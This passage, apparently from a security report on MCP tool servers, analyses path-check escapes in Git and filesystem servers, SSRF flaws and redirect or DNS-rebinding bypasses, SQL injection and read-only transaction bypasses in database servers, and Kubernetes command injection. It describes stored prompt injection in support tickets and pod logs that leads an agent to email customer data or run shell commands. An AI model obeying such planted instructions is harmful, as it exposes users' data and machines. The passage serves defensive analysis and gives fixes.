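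Cyata reported both problems on 24 June 2025, and the report was marked "informative", a label for reports that need no action, the next day. A second report on 6 July added the option injection and a way to run code. Anthropic then reopened the case and accepted it in September. The first decision is hard to defend, because users rely partly on such a setting when they choose what to keep near an agent, and a setting with no effect can leave them worse off than having no setting.

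The option injection flaw, CVE-2025-68144, let a requester get around the limit through the argument meant for a branch name. Cyata points out that Git usually writes empty output over the file the requester chose, which erases its contents. A check on `repo_path` would not have caught this, because the dangerous path was in a different argument.

CVE-2026-27735 involved a third argument, the list of files for `git_add`. This tool stages files, copying them into Git's storage for the next commit. According to OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026), the server used a function from the library GitPython that didn't enforce the repository's boundary for relative paths. A request to add `../taxes.txt` would have staged a file from the directory above, and the user would have published that file if they later published the commit. The developers switched to the Git program because it rejects such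 requests, although a library call is often safer than running a program.

The October 2026 flaw, the most instructive of the five, involves how Git locates a repository's data. That data is normally in a subdirectory named `.git`, but `.git` can also be a small text file that gives the data's location. Git uses such files for submodules (repositories inside other repositories) and extra working copies. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes an advisory of 28 October showing that tool calls could read and change an outside repository through a nested directory with such a file.

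The path check from December 2025 resolved symbolic links but not the pointer in a `.git` file, which only Git follows. The operating system treats the file as ordinary text, so `realpath` correctly resolves the directory containing it to a path inside the allowed repository. To cover this case, a check must also find where Git will keep its data and test that location. Such a check would accept most submodules, since their data normally lies within the outer repository, but it could refuse a legitimate working copy whose data is elsewhere.

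Fixes also take time to reach users. As rulestack notes, the setup in the project's README starts the server without specifying a version, so it isn't obvious which release a user is running. Geordie AI, a security vendor, reports in its guide *How to Actually Patch CVE-2025-68145, CVE-2025-68144, and CVE-2025-68143 in mcp-server-git* that the official image for Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, still contained version 0.6.2 after the 2025 fixes. A container does at least restrict the server to the directories the user has made available.

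### When a written file becomes running code

Many programs run commands named in files they read. Anyone who can write such a file can run code without calling a tool that starts programs.

Beber demonstrated this on a Mac. At login, macOS starts programs specified by files called launch agents, which are kept in a particular directory. He used a symbolic link to get out of the allowed directory and had Claude write a launch agent through the filesystem server. At the next login, the Calculator app opened. A working path check would have blocked the write, because the file was outside the allowed directory.

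Cyata's demonstration needed to write only inside an allowed directory. Git reads settings from each repository's `.git/config`, and some of these settings are commands. The researchers first considered hooks, scripts that Git runs at set moments, but Git runs a hook only if the file is marked as executable, and the filesystem server doesn't set that mark. They then found filters, commands that Git applies to a file's contents when someone stages it or checks it out. A filter doesn't need to be marked as executable because it is a line of text in the configuration. They created a repository with `git_init`, wrote its configuration with the filesystem server, and called `git_add`, which ran their command.

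Each server's tools worked as described. The filesystem server wrote text files in a directory where it had permission to write, and the Git server staged a file. The danger came from the combination, and neither server had access to the other's calls. Removing `git_init` eliminated the first step, but an agent that can write inside an existing repository's `.git` directory may still be able to change that repository's settings. A filesystem server could refuse to write there, but it would need similar rules for build scripts, editor settings and shell start-up files, and the list could never be complete because any new program can add to it.

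An attacker can also supply a repository that already contains a malicious Git configuration. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes a Git performance setting whose value is a command. Git runs that command during routine operations such as showing which files have changed, which coding agents perform when they start. In two agents, the command ran before the user had answered whether to trust the project. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) counted eight such flaws in seven coding agents, four of them unpatched at publication in September.

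Git doesn't copy another person's `.git/config` when it clones a repository, so Heaton's warning is mainly about projects that arrive as a zip file or on a shared drive. But The Hacker News' *Git Patches Flaw That Lets Malicious Repositories Execute Code During Recursive Clones* (2026) reports that in November Git fixed a flaw that let hooks in a repository's submodules run as code during recursive clones.

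### Why one limit needed so many repairs

A path check in application code predicts which file another program will open. To predict correctly, the developer has to reproduce the operating system's rules for links and names and, for the Git server, Git's rules for options, relative paths and `.git` files. If the check interprets paths differently from the program, a requester can look for a path that passes the check but opens something else. Most of the repairs added one more rule to the server. The January 2026 repair was sounder because it left the decision to Git, which opens the file anyway.

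A more favourable reading of the same history is that popular code attracts researchers, and the flaws they find in the Git server have become narrower. In mid-2025 a tool call could reach any repository on the machine, while the October 2026 flaw required a particular file to be in place already. This progress is real but uneven. rulestack also mentions a recent advisory about a regression in the filesystem server, a fault that a later code change introduced.

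The checks are still useful because they stop a model that picks the wrong directory by mistake and return an error it can act on. They are a weak defence against a requester who is trying to reach files outside the allowed directories. Files that must stay private need operating system limits on the whole server process, because those limits apply to every file the process opens, however Git or the server got the path.

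## Web addresses in the servers of Google, JPMorgan and a French agency

As with a file path, the tool server checks the text of a web address, but other systems determine what the address refers to. The domain name system (DNS) turns the host name into a numeric IP address, and a website can answer the request with a redirect. Outsiders run some of these DNS servers and websites, so they can influence where a request goes after the tool server has approved it.

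In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin wrote that five organisations had fixed server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws in their MCP servers after he reported them. The same type of flaw also affected fetch-mcp. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) names the five as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin is the same person as Syed, whose Internet-Draft proposes rules for checking addresses.

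The public evidence is strongest for Google, which published a vulnerability record crediting Mohiuddin. For the other four, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account, including his statement that JPMorgan's disclosure team confirmed the finding. He also says five US federal servers still have open findings.

### What an internal address can give away

Some internal addresses lead to other machines on the network, such as one that hosts an office wiki or a database's administration page. Others lead to the server's own machine. The loopback address `127.0.0.1` always refers to the computer making the request, and programs that listen only on that address often require no password because their developers expected only local users.

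On a rented cloud machine, the most valuable internal address is often that of the metadata service. Programs on the machine can request its name, region and settings from this service, as well as temporary credentials for the customer's other cloud services, such as file storage. This saves developers from keeping passwords in their code. Amazon and several other providers put the service at `169.254.169.254`, an address that works only from the machine itself. The original version of Amazon's service answers any plain request, so anyone who can make a program on the machine fetch the right page gets credentials with the permissions that the machine's owner assigned. Amazon's newer version stops the simplest forgeries by requiring a token, which a program must first obtain with a different kind of request.

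*OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a post on an anonymous security blog, cites the Capital One data breach as the best-known result of this kind of theft and reports that Microsoft's MarkItDown exposed Amazon keys. MarkItDown converts documents and web pages to Markdown, a simple text format, and its MCP server converts pages at addresses it receives in tool calls. A page of credentials is text, so the server can convert and return it like any other page.

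In a traditional web application, the attacker often can't see the reply to a forged request and has to find another way to get the data out. A tool server usually returns the reply by design. Fluid Attacks' *Server-side request forgery (SSRF) In n8n-mcp* describes a workflow automation server that returns the response body to the caller, who therefore needs no separate channel. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes the same type of flaw in a page-fetching server, where the tool result includes temporary cloud credentials.

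Servers often attach an access token to their outgoing requests, so a request to the wrong address can leak the token. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) records an SSRF flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, separate from the one Mohiuddin found. Depending on the configuration, the flaw leaked either the user's token or the service account's token, which has broader access. According to the entry, this could expose protected health information.

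*Otto Support*, by the security-testing company Bishop Fox, warns that one mishandled address in an MCP server can also let an attacker run code on a developer's laptop or gain initial access to a cloud account. Its case studies include MarkItDown and mcp-atlassian, a server for Atlassian's work-tracking and document products. In mcp-atlassian, an attacker can combine CVE-2026-27825 with a related flaw.

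### A redirect past a fixed base address

Google's toolbox connects agents to databases and web services. For a web service, the operator writes a base address into the configuration. The example configuration in Google's documentation page *HTTP* uses the address `https://api.example.com/data` and attaches an API key to each request. A tool built on this configuration can add a path taken from the tool call.

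Building an address on a fixed base is one of the stronger guards against SSRF, because the requester never supplies the whole address. But according to the CVE Program's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), a crafted path could still send the toolbox to internal addresses or to any outside site. The toolbox sanitized the parameters it received but did not restrict redirects after the first request.

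A website can answer a request with a redirect, a short reply that gives another address to try. Most HTTP software follows redirects automatically. The standard client in Go, the language of the toolbox, follows up to ten unless the developer supplies a function called `CheckRedirect` with a stricter rule. Google's developers had not set a restrictive rule, and their code did not check the IP address it was about to contact. An attack could go like this:

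1. A tool call supplies the path `/go?to=http://192.168.0.10/status`.
2. The toolbox adds it to the base, which gives `https://api.example.com/go?to=http://192.168.0.10/status`. The host is the one the operator chose.
3. The site at `api.example.com` has an open redirect, a page that sends visitors to whatever address the request names. It replies with a redirect to `http://192.168.0.10/status`.
4. The toolbox follows the redirect from inside the private network and returns the page.

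Checking the host name of the address in the second step would not stop the attack, because nothing is wrong with that address. Stanciuc reports that Google's fix added a guard against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges. The CVE Program record lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected. OSV's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) lists 1.4.0 as both the last affected version and the fixed version, so it is safest to install a later version.

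Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, on the assumption that the attack is easy and has no special preconditions. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) shows no separate assessment by the US government. Google's score seems a little high for the redirect route, which works only if the operator's chosen web service has an open redirect. However, the record also mentions a "direct destination swap", which may not need one.

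### One tool with an allowlist and one without

JPMorgan's open-source repository includes a documentation search server with two tools that fetch content. According to Mohiuddin, one tool checked the domain against an allowlist, while the other fetched any address the caller supplied. A caller refused by the first tool could therefore use the second. JPMorgan deployed a fix, and Mohiuddin rates the finding as medium severity.

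The allowlist may have been sound, but it covered only one tool, not every page fetch. If both tools had called one shared function that contained the check, any third tool that used it would have been protected automatically. The reference Git server now does something similar by checking the repository path at the start of every tool call.

According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's address. The adapted version therefore contained a sink that the original lacked, and even a thorough security review of the Amazon code would have missed it.

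Weaviate also used an allowlist for its repair, but applied it to the endpoint settings in its Google module, which determine where the module sends requests. The company restricted these settings to Google's API hosts. An allowlist works well here because a module written for Google's services doesn't need to contact anyone else's. Requests to such services usually carry a key, so the restriction probably protects the key as well.

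### An address that arrives in published data

DINUM runs the official MCP server for France's open-data platform, where public bodies and others publish datasets. Mohiuddin reported that the server fetched addresses supplied by these publishers. The dangerous value was already in the catalogue, whereas in the Google and JPMorgan servers it came from the tool call.

Suppose a user asks how many trees a town has. The model calls a tool with the dataset identifier `town-trees`. The server looks up the entry and downloads the file from the address the publisher gave, `https://example.org/trees.csv`. If the publisher had entered `http://192.168.0.10/status` instead, the same tool call would have made the server request an internal page.

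Checking the tool call's arguments can't prevent this, because the argument `town-trees` is harmless. An audit that traced only arguments through the code would also miss the problem. The data flows from external content to a sensitive operation entirely within the server, so this isn't a mixed chain. It doesn't require prompt injection, and users asked to approve each call would see nothing suspicious.

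A host allowlist is also hard to apply here. An open-data catalogue is useful partly because thousands of organisations can keep files on their own sites. A server for such a catalogue therefore has to accept most public hosts and refuse addresses that turn out to be internal.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) documents a similar flaw in ToolHive, a program that runs MCP servers in isolated containers. When ToolHive connected to a remote server, it found out how to log in by requesting addresses that the server supplied, without blocking private addresses or restricting redirects. ToolHive treats all MCP servers as untrusted and offers an egress proxy to limit their network access, but its own login code ran outside the containers, where those limits did not apply.

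### What the text of an address leaves open

Many servers try to recognise dangerous addresses by their text. A few examples show how little the text reveals:

| Address | How the text looks | Where the request goes |
|---|---|---|
| `https://example.com@example.org/` | Begins with the allowed host `example.com` | `example.org`, because the part before `@` is a user name |
| `http://2130706433/` | Contains no familiar private address | `127.0.0.1`, written as a single number |
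| `http://ip6-localhost/` | An ordinary host name | The server's own machine, on many Linux systems |
| `http://files.example.org/` | An ordinary host name | Whatever IP address the domain's owner has entered in DNS |

A standard URL parser handles the first two rows. It separates the user name from the host and converts the number to its usual form, much as `realpath` does for a path. The other two rows are harder because the host name is already in its usual form, and finding the address it points to requires a DNS lookup or the machine's hosts file.

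The third row comes from a server for CKAN, software that many governments use for open-data portals. Some of its tools took the portal's address as an argument. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33060* (2026) records that versions before 0.4.85 did not restrict this address, although a client for open-data portals has no legitimate reason to contact internal services. GCVE's *GHSA-3xm7-qw7j-qc8v* (2026) listed an allowlist of permitted portals first among its recommended fixes, ahead of blocking private address ranges. Five months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) reported that the fix could be bypassed because a filter on the host's text let `ip6-localhost` through. Version 0.4.106 added more names to the blocklist.

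Adding the reported name to the blocklist blocks that name, but the same method still works with a new one. Anyone who owns a domain can point a new name at an internal address in a few minutes, and no blocklist can include it in advance. An allowlist of portals would block all such names without having to list them.

Looking up the name before fetching is a real improvement, but a gap remains if the server looks it up twice. This is the gap that DNS rebinding exploits:

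1. A tool call supplies `http://files.example.org/`, whose owner also controls the domain's DNS answers.
2. The server looks up the name and gets `203.0.113.5`, a public address. The check passes.
3. The server gives the original text to its HTTP library, which looks up the name again.
4. The owner's DNS server now answers `192.168.0.10`, and the library connects to that machine.

Each lookup is correct when it happens. The domain's owner can tell other computers to cache an answer for only a second or so, which makes a second lookup likely. The filesystem server had the same kind of gap between checking a file and opening it, but an attacker needed write access to a directory to exploit it, whereas this attack requires only a domain name.

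"DNS rebinding" also refers to an attack on a server from outside. An attacker changes the address behind a web page's host name, so that the user's browser sends the page's requests to an MCP server on the user's machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) concerns this inbound attack on Google's toolbox. Version 0.25.0 introduced an `--allowed-hosts` option, which lets operators specify which host names incoming requests may use but does not restrict outgoing requests.

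### Checking the address that the connection uses

A safer server checks the IP address it will connect to and allows no second lookup. The full procedure has five steps:

1. **Limit the destinations.** The server builds the address on a fixed base, or accepts only named hosts, wherever its purpose allows. It parses the finished address and compares the whole host name, not the beginning of the text.
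2. **Resolve the name once.** One name can have several IP addresses, including IPv6 ones, and the server needs to keep the actual answers.
3. **Check the resolved addresses.** The server refuses loopback, private and link-local addresses, along with other ranges that don't belong to the public internet. The link-local range includes the metadata service.
4. **Connect to an address that passed.** The server still sends the original host name, because websites need it to choose the right page and to prove their identity over HTTPS.
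5. **Repeat everything after a redirect.** The server turns off automatic redirects and treats each new address as if it had come from a stranger.

In outline, with made-up helper functions, the code looks like this:

```js
let url = new URL(requested)
for (let hop = 0; hop < 5; hop++) {
  requireAllowedHost(url.hostname)
  const ip = await resolveOnce(url.hostname)
  requirePublicAddress(ip)
  const reply = await connectTo(ip, url) // no new lookup, no automatic redirect
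  if (!reply.location) return reply
  url = new URL(reply.location, url)
}
throw new Error("Too many redirects")
```

Each server in this section lacked at least one of these steps. Google's toolbox had a fixed base URL but did not check IP addresses or redirects. One of JPMorgan's tools did not use the list of hosts.

FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, saves developers from writing all this themselves. Its `ssrf_safe_fetch` function accepts only HTTPS, resolves the name, checks the result and connects directly to the checked address. It also limits the size of the reply and the total time, and it refuses all redirects, which is simpler than checking them. This would be inconvenient in a tool for reading the web, since many pages have moved, but it suits a server that fetches a few known documents.

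The fetch tool that Docker documents lets an operator list allowed hosts, and it then rejects any other host before making a network call. It also refuses non-public addresses when it connects, unless the operator sets `allow_private_ips`. An operator who sets this option to reach an internal wiki also permits connections to the metadata service, but listing the wiki as the only allowed host would remove most of that risk.

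Even developers who know about the problem can easily get these checks wrong. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reports an SSRF flaw in the functions `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp` of fetch-mcp version 1.1.0, the release that fixed an earlier SSRF flaw. OffSeq rates the new flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10, and version 1.2.0 is the first outside the affected range.

Some networks also make the procedure impossible to follow exactly. If a company sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy, the proxy usually looks up the host name, so the server can't choose the IP address. FastMCP has a separate mode for this, in which it relies on the proxy to block internal destinations. Network limits around the server are also useful because they still apply when the server's own check fails.

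Even a perfect check of this kind protects only internal addresses. It allows requests to public sites, and the web address in such a request can contain private data that the model has read elsewhere.

### The argument over "protocol pivoting"

In May 2026 Mohiuddin argued that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem. He predicted that, if so, teams that shared no code or owner would all produce the same flaw. After the five fixes, he wrote that this was when his argument "stopped being a guess".

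Bishop Fox describes SSRF in MCP servers as one of the "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* takes a similar but harsher view, complaining that knowledge of SSRF checks, which web security engineers have written for years, did not reach the developers of MCP servers.

Mohiuddin's prediction came true, but it is a weak test of the structural claim. Unrelated teams were building web applications with SSRF flaws long before MCP existed, so someone who thinks this is just an old bug would have predicted the same five reports. It would help to know how many servers he examined without finding the flaw. According to the blog post, a BlueRock Security scan of more than 7,000 publicly exposed MCP servers found SSRF flaws in 36.7% of them. That figure would support the structural claim only if it were clearly higher than the share among ordinary web services that fetch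 addresses for their users.

The JPMorgan case fits neither view neatly. Amazon's original documentation server uses MCP without this flaw, so the protocol does not make the flaw unavoidable. But developers at a large bank introduced it while adapting Amazon's code, even though they already had an allowlist in a neighboring tool.

Two things about this setting seem new. The developer of a web form knows that strangers will fill it in, whereas the developer of a tool server may expect a helpful model to pass on its user's wishes. The server's reply also goes back to the model, which can act on it. The MCP specification still has no rule for web addresses in tool arguments. It is fair to call that gap structural, but only in a modest sense, because the remedy is the same as for any web application.

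"Protocol pivoting", the name Mohiuddin attached to his October update, is more misleading. In his June draft, the term refers to an attack that moves from one agent protocol to another. An injected instruction makes an agent call an MCP tool against an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent through the Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol. The second agent inherits the first one's trust, then negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

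SSRF could supply the MCP step in that chain. The Google, JPMorgan, Weaviate and DINUM fixes, as Stanciuc describes them, don't involve a second agent or a second protocol, so they are evidence that SSRF is common but not that attackers can pivot this way. The draft describes no incident of pivoting and leaves the subject for further analysis. The chain is still a hypothesis, though a plausible one, because an agent that accepts delegated tasks may have no way to tell who first asked for them.

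The dispute mainly affects where the fix belongs. If the problem is structural, the official software kits should offer a safe fetching function, as FastMCP does, so that thousands of developers don't each have to write one. Such a function would be worthwhile even if the bug is old. But a kit can't choose the permitted hosts, because a documentation server may need only a handful, while DINUM's server has to fetch files from publishers all over the web.

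## Database queries in the PostgreSQL and SQLite servers

A tool server for a database sends it queries in SQL, which can delete data as well as read it. Some tools take a value, such as a book title, for use in a query that the developer wrote. The developer can make these tools safe by passing the value separately from the query. Other tools accept a whole query from the requester, so there is no fixed query to protect, and something else has to limit what the requester's query can do.

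The MCP project published reference servers for SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file, and PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate program that many users can share. The project has since archived both servers, and researchers have found ways to bypass the restrictions in each.

### A value that becomes part of the query

Suppose a small library has this table, called `books`:

| title | shelf |
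|---|---|
| Soil | public |
| Ferns | public |
| Ana's diary | private |

A made-up search tool takes a title and looks for it on the public shelf. Its developer could write the query in either of these ways:

```python
# joined: the title becomes part of the SQL text
db.execute(f"SELECT title FROM books WHERE shelf = 'public' AND title = '{title}'")

# bound: the title travels separately
db.execute("SELECT title FROM books WHERE shelf = 'public' AND title = ?", (title,))
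```

The two lines give the same answer for an ordinary title and different answers for others:

| Title in the tool call | Joined query returns | Bound query returns |
|---|---|---|
| `Soil` | Soil | Soil |
| `Ana's diary` | A syntax error | Nothing, because the book is private |
| `x' OR 'a' = 'a` | All three titles | Nothing, because no book has that title |

In the last row, the quotation mark after `x` closes the title, and the database parses the rest as another condition. Since `'a'` always equals `'a'`, every row matches, including the private one. This is SQL injection, in which a value from outside changes the meaning of the query.

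With the bound version, SQLite parses the statement before it replaces the question mark with the value. It then only compares the value with the titles, so quotation marks in the value have no special meaning. `execFile` protects a command in much the same way.

Parameters can stand only for values. A database needs the table name to parse and plan a query, so `SELECT * FROM ?` is a syntax error. Using a parameter for a column name may not raise an error. If a developer writes `ORDER BY ?` and binds the word `title`, SQLite treats the word as the same constant for every row, so the rows are left unsorted.

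Table names therefore need an allowlist, which here might contain `books` and `loans`. Quoting the name and escaping any quotation marks inside it would also prevent injection, but the requester could then ask for any table in the database.

### The SQLite server

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a SQL injection flaw in the SQLite server, whose code inserted unchecked input directly into a SQL statement. Trend Micro's main remedy is bound parameters, with an allowlist for table names.

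Parameterized queries suit only part of the SQLite server. PyPI's *SQLite MCP Server*, the official package page, lists three tools that take a complete SQL statement: `read_query`, `write_query` and `create_table`. Only `describe-table` builds a query around a value, the table name. According to *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check*, an analysis on a little-known site, the server inserts that name directly into the statement. An allowlist of table names would fix this. SQLite's `pragma_table_info` function also describes a table and accepts the table name as a bound parameter.

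For the tools that take whole queries, Trend Micro suggests letting a tool call supply the query and a separate list of values. An honest model saving a customer's message could then write a question mark in the query and put the message in the list, instead of joining the two and having to get the quotation marks right. This would not stop a hostile requester, who writes the query and can leave the list empty.

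The suggested patch also rejects any query that contains a semicolon, which separates SQL statements. Python's `execute` function already rejects SQLite queries with more than one statement, so this check may add little.

`write_query` was documented as running only `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE`, but its code rejected only `SELECT` and allowed every other command, including those that delete tables. eilonc-dev's *Fix* (2025), a code change proposed in April 2025, would have restricted the tool to the three documented commands. A maintainer closed it on 29 May without merging it because the project had archived the server.

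Trend Micro reported its own finding on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the repository was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch. This reply is defensible because the code was clearly labelled as a reference implementation and not for production, but it does not help people who still run the server.

It is unclear how many people use the SQLite server. Trend Micro says that developers forked (copied) it more than 5,000 times, and infers that thousands of agents now contain the flaw. But GitHub counts forks of a whole repository, and according to the package page, the SQLite server was one folder in a repository with the project's other servers, so many of those developers may never have used it.

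### How a read-only transaction came undone

The PostgreSQL server had a single query tool, which accepted any SQL. Its users wanted an agent to answer questions about data such as customer transactions without being able to change it. Binding parameters could not prevent changes, because the requester wrote the whole statement.

The server relied on a transaction, a group of statements that the database applies together or not at all. `COMMIT` ends a transaction and keeps its changes, while `ROLLBACK` ends it and discards them. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reproduces the code, which comes down to three calls:

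```js
await client.query("BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY")
const result = await client.query(sql)   // the requester's text
client.query("ROLLBACK")
```

If the text is `DROP TABLE books`, PostgreSQL refuses because the transaction is read-only. However, `client.query` accepts a string with several statements in it. Suppose the tool call contains `COMMIT; INSERT INTO books VALUES ('Moss', 'public')`. The database then receives this sequence:

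1. The server sends `BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY`, and PostgreSQL starts refusing writes.
2. The requester's `COMMIT` ends the transaction, and the restriction ends with it.
3. The requester's `INSERT` adds the book.
4. The server sends `ROLLBACK`. PostgreSQL warns that no transaction is in progress, and the new row stays.

The attack needs the `COMMIT` and the `INSERT` in the same tool call. An `INSERT` that follows only a `SELECT` would still run inside the read-only transaction, and a `COMMIT` alone would not help the attacker because the next tool call starts a new transaction.

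The fix makes the server use prepared statements, each of which PostgreSQL limits to a single SQL statement. It also closes the database connection after each call. The original server kept connections open in a shared pool, so a setting that one user changed could affect the next user. Datadog Security Labs set the query time limit to one millisecond, and other users' queries on that connection then failed until the server replaced the connection. Restricting the account's privileges would not have prevented this, because an ordinary account can change its own session settings.

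A researcher first reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog Security Labs found it independently and sent Anthropic a report with a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April, it sent the same patch to Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, and Zed released the fix that day.

Anthropic corrected the server's source code and archived the server on 29 May, but did not publish a corrected package. In August 2025, people were still downloading the flawed version 0.6.2 about 21,000 times a week. Archiving was a reasonable way to stop maintaining the server, but publishing the finished fix first would have protected many of these users.

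The Model Context Protocol project named no successor to either server. It keeps the archived code "for historical reference only" and directs users to a registry of servers from companies and community members.

### Where to put the limit

A developer who wants to let an agent read a database but not change it can inspect the query text, restrict the transaction or restrict the database account.

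| Place of the limit | What a hostile query can still do | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Query text | Anything the check fails to recognise | Refuses some legitimate queries |
| Transaction mode | End the transaction, if the server accepts several statements; otherwise, cause effects outside the tables | Very small for a tool that only reads |
| Account privileges | Read whatever the account can read, and slow the database down | Someone has to grant access table by table |

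mcp-database-server, a community server for several kinds of database, inspected the text. Its `read_query` tool accepted any query that began with `select`. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), which covers CVE-2025-59333, gives two reasons why this fails. The PostgreSQL driver accepts further statements after the first, and a `SELECT` can call functions that change data or disconnect other users. Prepared statements would deal with the extra statements but not with the functions. OSV lists every version up to 1.1.0 as affected and gives no fixed version.

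The check for `select` is also too strict. It rejects queries that begin with `WITH`, which analysts often use in long queries to name an intermediate result. Adding `WITH` to the permitted words would be unsafe because a `WITH` query in PostgreSQL can contain an `INSERT`.

More elaborate checks have failed too. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed flaws in two of its database servers. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that comments inside a statement got past the read-only check in its MySQL server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that its PostgreSQL server had an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* identifies the missing entry as `set_config`, a function that changes database settings from within a `SELECT`. AWS has fixed both servers.

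Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* describes a flaw in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases. ProxySQL combined a weak blocklist with a connection that accepted several statements at once. Its developers patched the flaw in version 4.0.9. Postgres MCP Pro went further by parsing each query, but researchers also bypassed its restricted mode. Forkast advised operators not to treat that mode as a security boundary.

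Read-only transaction mode is more reliable than checking a statement's text, because the database restricts what the statement does. But it was never meant to stop an attacker. In Drake's 2006 mailing-list discussion *BEGIN WORK READ ONLY;*, the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane called it "pretty useless from a protection standpoint". Another participant, Michael Fuhr, used it to guard against his own mistakes.

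The current PostgreSQL documentation page *SET TRANSACTION* warns that read-only mode "does not prevent all writes to disk". This mode forbids copying data into an ordinary table, but the list of forbidden commands does not include copying data out. An operator can make read-only transactions the default for an account, though the account's own sessions can switch that default off.

Account privileges are the most reliable defense because PostgreSQL checks them for every statement. If an account has only the `SELECT` privilege on `books`, then `COMMIT; INSERT INTO books ...` fails at the `INSERT`.

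AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a third flaw, in which a query got past the PostgreSQL server's read-only check and could run operating system commands on the database's machine. The flaw affected only installations whose database account was a superuser or had a special privilege for starting programs. On any other account, the text check failed in the same way, but PostgreSQL refused the command. AWS now calls the MySQL server's read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and describes the database user's permissions as the effective boundary.

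The drawback of privileges is mostly the administrative work. Fuhr pointed out that somebody has to set the right permissions on every object that a read-only account may need, and remember to do the same for new ones. Until someone does, the agent can't answer questions about a new table, which probably tempts some operators to connect it with an administrator's account. SQLite has no accounts, so an operator has to open the file in read-only mode or rely on the operating system's file permissions.

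A read-only account might still change data by calling a PostgreSQL function, because a function can run with its owner's privileges and, by default, any account may call a new one. A read-only transaction would block that change, which is a good reason to use both limits and to accept only one statement at a time. The text check can remain to catch a model's accidental mistakes, like the path checks in the file servers.

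None of this prevents the disclosure of data that the account is allowed to read. Willison (2025) saw "enormous risk" in connecting an agent to a Supabase database, even in read-only mode.

Some servers could avoid the problem by not accepting whole queries. A library assistant may need only to search for titles and list loans, which two tools with bound parameters would cover. Datadog Security Labs observes that agents often need more open-ended tools. Nobody can write a query in advance for every question an analyst might ask, but a developer who expects the same few questions every day loses little by writing those queries in advance.

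### Text that waits in the database

Trend Micro also considers what happens when injected text stays in the database and a model reads it later. In its example, customers send support tickets through a web form, and an agent with access to email handles every ticket marked "open". The filter against prompt injection checks only tickets marked "pending".

An attacker submits a ticket whose text breaks out of the query that stores it and adds a second ticket, already marked "open". The second ticket contains instructions for a language model. When the agent reads them, the model follows them and emails a file of customer data to the attacker. Trend Micro calls this stored prompt injection and compares it to an attacker saving a script on a website that then runs in later visitors' browsers.

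The example is hypothetical, and SQL injection matters less to it than the description suggests. The injection only sets the ticket's status to "open" so that the ticket passes the filter. Anyone can put instructions in an ordinary ticket, and a query with bound parameters will store them exactly as written. Binding prevents the database from treating the text as SQL, but a model that later reads the ticket may still follow the instructions.

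Trend Micro's broader advice therefore matters more here than its patch. The company recommends treating stored content as possibly hostile wherever it came from, and requiring approval or other limits before an agent with sensitive access can use tools such as email. In the example, the agent could have read the same ticket safely if it could email only the customer who had reported a problem, and only after a staff member approved the message.

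## Kubernetes pod logs that shape a later tool call

A log, like a support ticket in a database, can hold a stranger's text until a model reads it. Programs log requests, errors and other events, and their operators read the logs when something breaks. A web server may log the search term or browser name that each visitor sends, so an agent that reads the log also reads whatever text visitors put in those fields.

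mcp-server-kubernetes connects agents to Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers on a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and operators manage them with a command-line program called `kubectl`. The server has tools for reading a pod's log, changing how many copies of a program run, and running commands inside a pod. In 2025 researchers disclosed two flaws through which a line in a log could lead to a shell. Hou and colleagues classify both as mixed chains, along with six of the other 30 confirmed flaws in their collection.

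### From a log line to a shell

CVE-2025-53355 affected several tools, including `kubectl_scale`, which sets the number of copies. Corgea's *MCP Server Kubernetes vulnerable to command injection in several tools* reproduces the code. Shortened, it does this:

```js
execSync(`kubectl scale deployment ${name} --namespace=${namespace}`)
```

A deployment is a program that Kubernetes keeps running in a set number of copies, and a namespace is a named section of the cluster. As in the text editor, the server put arguments into a string that a shell interpreted. Given the namespace `default; date`, the shell would have run `kubectl` and then `date`.

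The advisory includes a demonstration that starts from a log. With a harmless command in place of the original one, it goes like this:

1. A pod's log contains a message that asks the assistant to scale a deployment named `test` in the namespace `default; date`.
2. The user asks for the pod's log and doesn't mention scaling.
3. The model calls `kubectl_logs`, and the server returns the log with the message in it.
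4. The model follows the message and calls `kubectl_scale` with that namespace.
5. The server passes the finished string to a shell, which runs both commands.

The second command runs on the machine that hosts the MCP server, with the server's privileges. That machine may be an operator's laptop with credentials for the whole cluster, so text from inside a container can lead to a command that runs outside the container.

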